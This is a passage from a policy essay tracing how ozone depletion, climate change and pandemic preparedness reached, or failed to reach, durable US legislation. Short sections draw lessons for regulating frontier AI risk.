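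Attention then faded, much as Downs's cycle would suggest. Many Americans thought the ban had solved the problem, while the use of CFCs in cooling and electronics kept growing. The scientific case also seemed to weaken, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% by 1984. Dianne Dumanoski, who covered the issue for the *Boston Globe*, recalls in *Ozone Update* the irony that the academy played down the danger shortly before the hole appeared.

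But the 1977 provision, a product of public concern in the 1970s, remained law. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to use it, and the settlement committed the agency to decide on further rules by a timetable that ran into 1987.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian microbiologist who ran the UN Environment Programme, had meanwhile kept international talks going. In March 1985 they produced the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that the convention disappointed many people by leaving out controls. Each side had preferred the rule that would require it to change least. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, which they had already stopped using, while the European Community offered to cap production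 capacity, because its firms had plenty of unused capacity. The delegates did agree to work towards a binding protocol, if possible by 1987.

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay was about 40% below its 1960s level. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed so hard to believe. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites had missed the drop because their software automatically rejected readings so far below model predictions.

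Formal negotiations began in December 1986. Benedick describes governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union as adamantly opposed to controls, and says his team found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Most other countries were indifferent. An Indian diplomat told him it was a "rich man's problem".

One dispute was over whether to limit production or consumption. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the control article for the United States, described it in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40% of what they produced, so they could have met a cut by exporting less, leaving their foreign customers short. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner, Reinstein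 and a European friend agreed that the treaty should limit both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it.

The protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which removed the commercial advantage of refusing to join. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period.

### Did the hole force the treaty?

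IISD gives the usual account that the discovery of the hole "spurred on" the move from research to controls. Benedick disagrees. He says that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone at middle latitudes, where most people in industrialised countries live. In his view, the treaty was "not a response to harmful developments or events" but a precaution against a theoretical danger.

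In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin accepts that the negotiators formally set the unexplained hole aside, but argues that it changed how they discussed the risk. The models had failed to predict a huge loss, so a forecast of small losses no longer sounded reassuring. Officials could more easily argue from the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere, and Litfin gives much of the credit to "knowledge brokers", mainly at the EPA, who put the science into terms that negotiators could use.

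Simple arithmetic shows why this way of presenting the problem favoured deep cuts. Suppose the amount of a CFC in the atmosphere is rising by 4% a year while 1% of it breaks down each year. Emissions must then be adding 5% a year. To keep the amount steady, they would have to fall by four-fifths, to match the 1% that breaks down. Halving them would still leave the amount growing by 1.5% a year. An official who wants to stop chlorine rising therefore needs a very large cut, even if a model predicts only a small loss of ozone.

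The participants disagree about how much the hole mattered. Reinstein, who sat on the same delegation as Benedick, remembers it as "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* takes a position in between, saying that scientists were still debating the cause but that the losses were a "vivid backdrop" to the talks. Benedick also had a reason to minimise the hole's role when he urged senators in 2005 to act on climate change before all the evidence was in, since a treaty based on theory alone made a better precedent. Litfin's claim is hard to test because a change in how people talk about a risk leaves few traces.

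The discovery of the ozone hole did not put ozone on the policy agenda. By the time Farman's team published, Congress had passed its precautionary law, the United States had banned CFC spray cans, and diplomats had planned a protocol for 1987. When negotiators signed the protocol, they did not yet know that CFCs had caused the hole. Preliminary results from an Antarctic expedition came out about two weeks later, and the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, established the link only in March 1988.

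The timing is consistent with the hole having affected how deep the cuts were. Governments could not agree on even a spray-can ban before the hole was reported, but afterwards they accepted a 50% cut across all uses. The same two years also brought the EPA's court timetable, a major international scientific assessment and a change of position by American industry, so comparing before and after cannot isolate the hole's effect. The hole probably made a strong treaty easier to reach without being the reason one was under negotiation. This is a smaller role than most popular accounts give it, and is closer to Litfin's account than to Benedick's.

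### Skin cancer and a hole in the shield

Ozone loss was a remote, global problem, but people could imagine getting skin cancer from the extra ultraviolet light. Reinstein says that the Nordic countries and New Zealand were especially concerned, because depletion was greatest near the poles and light-skinned people are at greatest risk. President Reagan had skin cancers removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987. Writers have often suggested that this influenced him, though no one can show that it did.

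In spring 1987, in the last attempt to weaken the American position, opponents within the administration argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The argument drew intense ridicule, and Benedick credits the backlash with leading to Reagan's personal decision to support strong controls. The proposal would have shifted responsibility from the producers to anyone who went outdoors, so the dispute was a fight over what Deborah Stone calls the causal story.

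The sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared public reactions to ozone depletion and climate change in a paper published in 2000. He assumed that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more. They could still understand ozone depletion, he argued, because it matched images they already knew from popular culture, of a protective shield with a hole that let in dangerous rays. It was also a "hot crisis", an immediate and concrete risk that mattered in everyday life. He thought climate change lacked both advantages.

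His argument explains public concern better than it explains the treaty, whose details came from specialists. The word "hole" came into use only after 1985, so it cannot explain the boycott of spray cans a decade earlier, though people were already talking about an ozone "shield". The "hole" is actually a severe seasonal thinning, a description that would probably have alarmed fewer people.

### DuPont and the substitutes

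A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter. In the mid-1970s DuPont promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health, but it insisted that no such evidence existed. Around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes.

In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls. DuPont also supported a limit. New evidence of damage cannot fully explain this change, because the link between CFCs and the ozone hole was still unproven. American firms also faced the prospect of new EPA rules that would bind them but not their foreign competitors, whereas a treaty would bind both.

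Reinstein adds a commercial explanation. DuPont was working on alternatives and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries did not yet have any, so he saw the talks partly as a trade contest between companies that could move into the new market and those that were behind. Benedick instead calls American industry pragmatic and says it recognised the growing scientific consensus. The two explanations are compatible. DuPont's head start was limited, however, because nobody was selling the main replacements on a large scale in 1987.

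DuPont's second change of position was more closely tied to evidence. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request that the company stop making CFCs. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had fallen over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, which must have made the promise easier to keep.

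Most substitutes reached the market after the treaty. Its targets were beyond the best technology available in 1987, according to Benedick, but they led firms to expect that research into alternatives would be profitable. Within four months of the treaty, several hundred industry representatives gathered at a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. The telephone company AT&T announced a citrus-based replacement for the CFCs used to clean circuit boards. The negotiators in 1987 needed only confidence that substitutes were possible.

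### Tightening in steps

The Montreal Protocol included a procedure for revising it. Expert panels would periodically review the science and technology, and governments could speed up existing cuts without negotiating a new treaty. They used this procedure almost immediately.

| Agreement | Main limits for industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Five CFCs: freeze at 1986 levels, then a 20% cut from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Three halons (fire-extinguishing chemicals): freeze only |
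| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons: complete phase-out by 2000, with limited exceptions |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs: phase-out brought forward to 1996. First limits on HCFCs, an early group of substitutes |
| Kigali, 2016 | Gradual reduction of HFCs, later substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate |

The proof of March 1988 was the main reason for the early revisions, and the hole's influence on them is hard to dispute. Alarm also helped, as when NASA warned in early 1992 that a hole might open over the northern hemisphere. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) reports that the Senate voted 96 to 0 to demand a faster phase-out, and that President Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. The magazine, which was sceptical of the issue, complained that the danger of a northern hole had already passed. No such hole opened that year, but the ozone losses elsewhere were real.

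Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

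Recovery is uneven from year to year. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades, with a peak ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong polar winds. The treaty's exemption for chemicals that factories use as raw materials may matter more than the weather. Negotiators allowed it because they expected this use to decline, but it rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. A study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) estimates that the resulting leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

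### What AI shares with the ozone case

Like CFCs in the 1980s, frontier AI comes from a small number of companies, so a rule would need to bind only a few. Warnings about AI also rest partly on theory, as the warnings about CFCs did. Benedick points out that chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled with no visible effect on ozone before the collapse began. Nobody has shown that AI risk has a similar threshold, but an absence of disasters would not rule one out. A modest first law with scheduled reviews is probably the easiest part of the ozone treaty to copy.

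AI lacks other features of the ozone case. Scientists could settle the argument over CFCs by measuring chlorine and ozone in the air, whereas the most convincing proof of loss of control might be the event itself. DuPont could sell its customers another refrigerant, but the abilities that worry people about frontier AI are largely the ones that buyers pay for. CFCs were only 2% of DuPont's business, while AI is the whole business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trade bans also work better on chemicals than on software, which people can copy. Finally, governments want AI for their armed forces. In 1987 the American and Soviet governments both wanted to protect military uses of halons, which got a freeze instead of a cut.

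Loss of control over AI has popular images, as ozone depletion did, but no present harm as familiar as skin cancer. The gradual loss of human influence has neither popular images nor a familiar harm, and there is no single product that a treaty could phase out.

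## Historical case: climate change

American officials hoped to repeat the success of the Montreal Protocol with greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Almost forty years later, the United States still has no law that caps these emissions across the economy, although climate change has reached the federal agenda at least once in every decade since the 1960s.

Climate change has received a great deal of attention, some legislation and very little durable legislation. Officials pay attention when they hold hearings, make speeches and introduce bills, and they legislate when they pass a bill. A law is durable if it survives a change of government and still does roughly what its supporters intended.

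### Warnings in 1965 and 1979

In 1965 a group of climate experts told President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide could cause "marked changes in climate". Their warning appeared in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee that also dealt with sewage, solid waste and contaminated soil. The historian Spencer Weart, in the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), credits the panel with putting the issue on the official agenda at the highest level, though many of the other items seemed more pressing. Voters were angry about smog and filthy rivers.

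Attention rose again after droughts in the early 1970s caused famines abroad and hurt American farmers. In May 1976 a congressional committee began the first hearings devoted to climate change. Members introduced six climate bills in 1977 and six more in 1978, when Congress passed the National Climate Program Act. The act created an office to coordinate research but gave it only a few million dollars and little power over the agencies involved. Members introduced no climate bills in 1979 and no more than one a year until the late 1980s.

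Yet the scientific case became much stronger in 1979. A National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting "until it is too late". Weart recounts that when a scientist told one official about problems that might develop in fifty years, the official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine." Officials were also busy with an oil crisis, as revolution in Iran had cut oil exports and drivers were queuing for petrol. President Carter had committed himself to producing more coal and synthetic fuel, which would make warming worse.

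### The hearing of June 1988

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee about global warming in November 1987, but the testimony drew little attention. He suggested to the staff that such hearings would get more attention in hot weather. On 23 June 1988, with Washington close to 100°F and a severe drought across much of the country, he testified again. He said he was 99% certain that the warming was not a natural variation.

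Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado organised the hearing, and how far he staged it is disputed. In a 2007 interview, Frontline's *Timothy Wirth*, he recalled that his office had asked the Weather Bureau for the hottest day of the summer, and that they had opened the windows the night before so that the air conditioning would not work. In 2015 he told the *Washington Post* that the story was untrue, and the newspaper concluded that a bill's timetable had determined the date. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a history of climate denial, sets out evidence that the day was chosen for its heat. The climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote in 1989 that Wirth had picked it months ahead because it was the anniversary of Washington's hottest day. An aide to Wirth told Grist, in *A Climate Hero* (2008), that they had tried to work out when it would be really hot. Wirth's office very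 probably wanted a hot day, but it is much less certain that anyone opened the windows. Histories of the hearing agree that Wirth moved Hansen to the front of the witness list in case the television crews left early.

Hansen did not blame the drought on global warming. The Associated Press (2018), republishing its original report, opens with his denial. Television news and the public connected the two anyway, and that connection made the hearing effective. Gradual warming does not meet Birkland's criteria for a focusing event, but a dramatic statement during a heatwave happens at a known time, and reporters and senators hear it together.

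Wirth was also building on existing work. Members of Congress had introduced several climate bills in 1987, four of which mentioned "global warming", and a tax on carbon emissions was under serious study before the summer of 1988. By September the Los Angeles Times (1988) was describing "reams of legislation". The number of bills reached a record later that year, and hearings peaked in 1989.

Wirth had a solution ready, as Kingdon advises. His bill had 18 parts and, by his recollection, about 18 Senate co-sponsors. It called for a 20% cut in emissions by 2000, a target Congress never enacted. Wirth sees a direct line from the hearing to the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, the Energy Policy Act of 1992 and the climate treaty of that year. Weart counts a stronger federal research effort as the only solid result of those decades. Weart is right if the test is whether emissions fell, but Wirth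 has a better case on attention, since a Republican president signed a climate treaty.

Research was the only response that both sides wanted. People worried about warming expected more studies to create irresistible pressure for action, and opponents of regulation welcomed the delay. Congress created a permanent research programme in 1990, and its budget reached $1.8 billion by 1995, though some of that was existing money under a new label. Whenever the issue returned, officials could respond with a study that imposed no costs on industry. This is probably the best general explanation of how a risk can repeatedly reach the agenda without much happening.

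### What raises attention, and by how much

Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011), in *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969–2005*, tested whether indicators, focusing events and feedback, the three factors emphasized in agenda theories, raise media and congressional attention to climate change. Their indicators were the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the US Climate Extremes Index, which measures how much of the country has unusual heat, cold, drought or rain. They used high-profile international events as focusing events and the findings of climate science as feedback. They fitted a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each series depends on its own past values and those of the others. This makes it possible to separate the effect of a summit from the tendency of attention to persist and from the effects of news coverage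 and Congress on each other.

All three factors generally raised attention, though they worked differently on the news media and on Congress. The study is better evidence for the theories than a collection of famous cases, because it includes years when attention was low. But it follows one issue in one country, and carbon dioxide rose throughout the period, which might help explain a long upward trend in attention but cannot explain the 1989 peak or the mid-1990s slump. The study also tests what raised attention, not what led to legislation, and Congress never limited greenhouse emissions in those 37 years.

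Public concern about climate change was broad but weak. *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making* (Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2007 survey in which 833 Americans rated their concern about ten issues. Global warming scored almost 7 out of 10 but ranked eighth, behind issues such as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, energy, Social Security and the economy. Fewer than one in five respondents expected it to have a significant effect on the country within ten years. The response rate was only 6.9%, so the exact scores are unreliable, but the low ranking is consistent with how politicians behaved.

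Extreme weather turns a distant harm into a present one, but its measured effects on public opinion are too small or local to close this gap. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin (2012) matched national surveys to the weather where each respondent lived. For roughly every 3°F the past week was above normal, people were one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. A week 10°F above normal would therefore raise that share by about three points, and the effect soon faded.

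Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) found that support for Californian ballot measures that would protect the environment but cost voters money was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in neighbourhoods within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire. The effect shrank with distance, and it was concentrated in Democratic areas and close to zero in strongly Republican ones. Fires do not break out at random, so some of the difference may have other causes, although the two researchers tested how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain it. If they are right, a fire mostly adds votes where climate measures were already popular. Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on experience and climate opinion in 2019 and found mixed evidence overall and at best a weak effect.

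### From Rio to 95–0

In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Industrialised countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for missing the target. The US Senate approved the treaty within months, but American emissions kept rising.

Governments were due to negotiate the next step, a binding agreement, in Kyoto in December 1997. That July the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators opposed any treaty that bound industrialised countries without also binding developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. But the Rio treaty, which the Senate had approved, rested on the principle that industrialised countries would act first.

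Wirth, who had become the chief American negotiator, told Frontline that he had not taken the vote very seriously because the resolution was not binding. But it showed President Clinton that he lacked the 67 votes needed to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and he never submitted it. The Senate had accepted an earlier treaty that required almost nothing of American industry, but it opposed one that would require more. It had also let a tax on the energy content of fuels die in 1993, after the House passed it. Democrats came to believe that the tax had contributed to their loss of Congress in 1994, and members introduced almost no climate bills in the years that followed.

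### Organised doubt and party loyalty

Opponents of regulation only needed legislators to think the science was unsettled, so that waiting would look responsible. Around 1990, an adviser in the first Bush White House wrote in a memorandum that the best response to concern was "to raise the many uncertainties". The Global Climate Coalition, funded by dozens of large corporations, lobbied officials and supplied journalists with material. Republicans began inviting sceptical scientists to congressional hearings, mostly the same half-dozen or so for the next twenty years. Hearings that had been briefings became debates, and members who listened could reasonably conclude that the experts disagreed.

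An industry plan from the late 1990s, quoted in WHYY's television documentary *The Power of Big Oil Part Two*, defined victory as the point when "recognition of uncertainties" had become part of the "conventional wisdom". Industry representatives said nobody carried out the plan, so it is better evidence of intention than of effect. Reporters made that goal easier to reach. Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) argue in *Climate change and journalistic norms* that habits such as seeking drama, novelty and balance led American journalists to misrepresent how far scientists agreed.

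Doubt about global warming became harder to change once it was a sign of party loyalty. In 1997 Gallup found that just under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, against roughly four in ten Republicans. Politicians were slower to divide, and the Republican platform that year still called for lower emissions. They split with the rise of the Tea Party movement, which opposed nearly all new government action. Republicans who supported limits on emissions then risked a well-funded primary challenger. John McCain, who had sponsored climate bills and run for president on the issue, withdrew his support for legislation because, he said, he was "facing a primary from the whackos".

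After the 2010 elections, few Republicans would raise climate change. The American Institute of Physics history notes that funding for groups that lobbied for fossil fuels fell sharply because they had little left to do. A count of lobbying records would therefore wrongly suggest that industry had lost interest. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a non-decision. Democrats could still talk about climate change as often as they liked. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island gave 279 speeches on it, almost one a week, before ending the series in January 2021. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of congressional floor speeches between 1996 and 2015, takes its name from the series. The speeches kept the subject in the Congressional Record, but it stayed off the decision agenda for most of the time the series ran.

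### Cap-and-trade and the Inflation Reduction Act

The best chance for a limit on emissions came in 2009. Barack Obama had promised one, and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. In June the House voted 219 to 212 for a cap-and-trade bill, which would have set a declining cap on emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill's sponsors had made many concessions to industry, so even supporters were lukewarm, and most Americans had barely heard of it. Over about five years, companies that relied on fossil fuels spent roughly $1 billion lobbying Congress on climate change, ten times as much as environmental groups and the renewable energy industry.

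Obama's advisers had also debated whether to spend his political capital on health care, climate or both, and put health care first. The country was in its worst recession for decades. Facing a filibuster, Senate leaders gave up on the climate bill in July 2010 without a vote. Lobbying and competition from other priorities both help explain the failure, but it is hard to say which mattered more because they happened at the same time. The bill would have been difficult to pass in the Senate in any year, since several Democrats came from states that produced coal or oil.

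By August 2022 the Democrats had given up on putting a price on carbon dioxide, after voters rejected carbon taxes in American states and Australia and protesters forced the French government to abandon a fuel tax. The Inflation Reduction Act, passed that month, mainly paid people and companies to switch to clean energy, though it also charged large oil and gas facilities a fee for excess methane. Its supporters presented it as a law about jobs, factories and household bills. Developers could claim a much larger tax credit if they paid the local going wage and trained apprentices, and electric cars qualified for a buyer's credit only if they were assembled in North America. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote was essential, also got new oil and gas leasing into the bill. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with no Republican in favour. Analysts expected the law to help cut emissions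 by about 40% by 2030. Its cost to the Treasury had no fixed limit because anyone who qualified could claim the credits.

Its supporters also hoped the money would protect the law. Much of the new investment went to Republican districts, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked Speaker Johnson not to repeal the credits hastily. In July 2025 Congress cut them back severely, and only two House Republicans voted against the final bill. The credit for new electric cars ended that September. Wind and solar projects that started construction after 4 July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture lasted longer. Democrats had passed the law through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster, and Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of it.

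| Peak of attention | What Congress did | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Created a climate research office | Attention collapsed in 1979, and the office stayed weak |
| 1988–92 | Funded a research programme and approved the Rio treaty | Research continued for decades, but the country missed the emissions target |
| 2007–10 | Put about $26 billion for climate work into the 2009 stimulus, but did not pass cap-and-trade | The money helped the solar and electric-car industries to grow |
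| 2019–22 | Passed the Inflation Reduction Act | Congress ended or shortened many of the credits in 2025 |

Executive action proved even easier to reverse. Environmental groups had used the Clean Air Act of 1970 to win a Supreme Court ruling in 2007 that greenhouse gases counted as pollution. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found them dangerous, which obliged it to regulate them. The agency repealed that finding in February 2026, and states and health groups went to court. In January 2026, President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from the Rio treaty. His administration had already dismissed the scientists working on the next national climate assessment. The 1990 research law requires that report, but producing it depends on officials who are willing to carry out the law.

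A law phasing down HFCs, the climate-warming substitutes for CFCs, has fared better. Congress attached it to a huge pandemic relief bill in December 2020, and the press and public barely noticed. Manufacturers supported it because they had replacements for HFCs to sell, and the 2025 law did not change its timetable.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The atmosphere is a global commons, which every country uses and none controls. A country that cuts emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Loss of control over AI poses the same problem if an escaped system could do harm anywhere. American legislators repeat the argument behind the Senate's 95–0 vote when they say that limits on American developers would only help Chinese ones. The argument is weaker for harms that stay within one country, because a country that makes chatbots safer for its own children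 keeps most of the benefit.

Both problems also have concentrated opponents, as Wilson's scheme predicts. But transport, heating, farming and industry all use fossil fuels, so nearly every state had workers and companies who expected to lose from climate policy. Safety duties on frontier AI would apply to only a few firms, as the limits on CFCs did. A law against structural harm from AI would be more like a climate law, because it would have to cover the many employers and agencies that use AI.

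The largest difference between climate change and AI risk is speed. Fifty-seven years passed between the warning to Johnson and the Inflation Reduction Act, which gave climate policy time to fail several times and still accomplish something. If the shorter estimates of the time until loss of control are right, legislators may get only one or two attempts. A slow loss of human influence would leave more time, but it has no measure like the carbon dioxide record and no events like the heatwaves that let Wirth tie a gradual process to a particular moment.

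Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that most of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, while the company was publicly stressing uncertainty. By contrast, staff at AI companies, including some chief executives, publicly describe the danger of their own product. This makes it harder to dismiss the concern as the invention of outsiders hostile to business, though sceptics can treat the warnings as advertising for a powerful product. A company's warnings also don't show what legislation it will accept. Shell, General Electric and DuPont joined the coalition that lobbied for climate legislation in 2009 on condition that their own industries won concessions.

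Climate change also began as a bipartisan concern. In 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to use the "White House effect" against the greenhouse effect, and in 2008 both presidential candidates supported a cap on emissions. By 2010, few Republicans running for Congress could support one without political risk.

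## Historical case: preparing for pandemics

In 2005 and 2006 Congress set aside about $6 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic that had not begun. After COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, Congress turned down most of a far larger plan to prepare for the next pandemic. Organised opposition explains much of what went wrong with climate policy, but pandemic preparedness faces hardly any, so it gives a clearer idea of how long attention lasts without such opposition.

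### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and laboratories found a swine influenza virus in him and several other recruits. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 675,000 Americans. David Sencer, director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country before winter. President Ford announced the campaign on 24 March.

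Scientists had said a swine flu pandemic was possible, but the health secretary's note to the White House budget office projected that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg quote the note in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which they wrote after the next health secretary asked them to find out what had gone wrong.

Insurers refused to cover the makers of the 1976 swine flu vaccine, and the vaccination campaign stalled until August, when Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, with roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials stopped the campaign in December. No pandemic had come, and the outbreak had never spread beyond Fort Dix.

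Sencer lost his job, and newspapers treated the campaign as a fiasco. Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism was that officials decided in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. They could have made it, stored it and agreed on what evidence would justify using it. It is harder to say how much lasting damage the episode did. No president made pandemic flu a priority again until 2005, but for most of that time presidents also had little cause for alarm.

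### Bird flu and the memory of 1918

The H5N1 strain of bird flu first killed people in 1997, when it infected 18 people in Hong Kong and six died. It returned in 2003. By the end of 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed fewer than 150 human cases, all in Asia and more than half of them fatal. The virus did not pass easily between people, but health officials feared it would evolve to do so.

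The 1918 pandemic, which killed about 0.65% of Americans, gave officials a way to turn this small number into a large one. The same share of the 2005 population of 296 million is 1.9 million people, the federal plan's figure for deaths in a severe pandemic.

President Bush spent part of August 2005 reading *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. According to his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, he came back from his ranch wanting a national strategy. She told this story publicly in 2020, when it reflected well on both of them, but the timing is consistent with her account. In October 2005, scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 virus and that it had probably come from birds.

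On 1 November Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion. About $5 billion of this was for vaccines and antiviral drugs, including $2.8 billion to develop faster ways of making vaccine. Congress granted $3.8 billion that December and $2.3 billion the following June. It had previously spent $50 million to $100 million a year on influenza. The December law also protected vaccine makers from lawsuits, the threat of which had held up the 1976 campaign.

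The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) followed in December 2006. It put the health department in charge of the medical side of any federal emergency response and required a new health security strategy every four years. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market.

DeLeo credits this success to the slow build-up of cases, and the dates fit that explanation well. Each outbreak in Asia served as a near-miss, and officials knew from 1918 what a pandemic would look like. But a near-miss and the memory of 1918 were also present in 1997, when Congress did little, and in 1976, when they led to a campaign that the government had to abandon.

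Hurricane Katrina is probably part of the difference. It struck New Orleans at the end of August 2005 and made the federal government look incompetent. A month later, before Bush had made his request, the Senate voted to add $3.9 billion for pandemic flu. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) lists both the 2005 hurricane season and bird flu among the causes of the 2006 law. If that is right, the disaster raised attention to a different hazard instead of crowding it out.

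Planners also prepared for the wrong virus. The 2009 pandemic came from pigs, not poultry, seems to have started in Mexico, and was far milder than they had expected. *The Chronicle of a Disease Foretold*, a study of how influenza became a security issue, concludes that much of the science behind the planning was wrong. Some of the spending was useful anyway, because a faster way to make vaccine helps against any strain. That was an advantage over 1976, when nearly everything depended on a single forecast about one virus.

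### Panic and neglect

Public health officials call the usual pattern of pandemic funding "panic and neglect". Congress approves a large sum of emergency money during an alarm. That money runs out, while the routine budget that maintains laboratories and staff stagnates or shrinks.

| Alarm | Money the president asked for | What Congress gave |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion, in two parts |
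| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion, after about seven months |
| The next pandemic, 2021 | $65 billion over seven to ten years | No programme on anything like this scale |

The main routine grant is Public Health Emergency Preparedness, which pays state and local health departments to run laboratories, track disease and train for emergencies. It started after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001 at more than $900 million a year. By 2014, when Ebola reached the United States, it had fallen to about $640 million. Congress had also just cut the equivalent programme for hospitals by about a third, to $255 million. In 2019, after the Ebola epidemic, the health department grant was $675 million.

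The CDC's preparedness grant to health departments was $735 million in 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025), a budget request from a group that campaigns for such funding. After inflation, that is roughly half the grant's original value. The group argues that emergency money cannot make up the difference, because a health department can't build a permanent staff on funds that will expire. In 2016, while Congress argued over Zika, the CDC took about $44 million from this routine grant to fight the disease.

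The US national stockpile gave out about 85 million respirator masks during the 2009 pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. In early 2018, as its Ebola funding ran down, the CDC was planning to scale back its work against epidemics in 39 of 49 countries.

After the Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration created a directorate for global health security in the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's new national security adviser, merged it into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction, and its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left. Beth Cameron, who had run the office under Obama, said the White House had dissolved it. Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate, replied that the reorganisation was sensible and that the experts had stayed. President Biden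 restored the original directorate in 2021. Nobody can show that keeping it would have changed the course of COVID-19, but the case shows how easily a president can remove an office that exists only because an earlier president wanted it.

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which PAHPA created, survived the years of neglect and helped pay for the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Peters and Hogwood found that bursts of attention in other fields also left lasting institutions.

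### After COVID-19

COVID-19 raised the CDC's regular budget, but inflation has since roughly cancelled out the increase. Core funding grew by 9.0% in the 2022 budget year and 11.2% in 2023, about 21% in total, and has been flat since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). Consumer prices rose by roughly a fifth between 2021 and 2026.

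The larger plan for the next pandemic fell far short of its target, but Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022 as part of a must-pass spending bill. The act wrote some of the programmes created during COVID-19 into permanent law and established a White House office for pandemic preparedness. By mid-2025 that office had almost no staff, so its legal mandate had protected it only slightly better than presidential support had protected the directorate dissolved in 2018.

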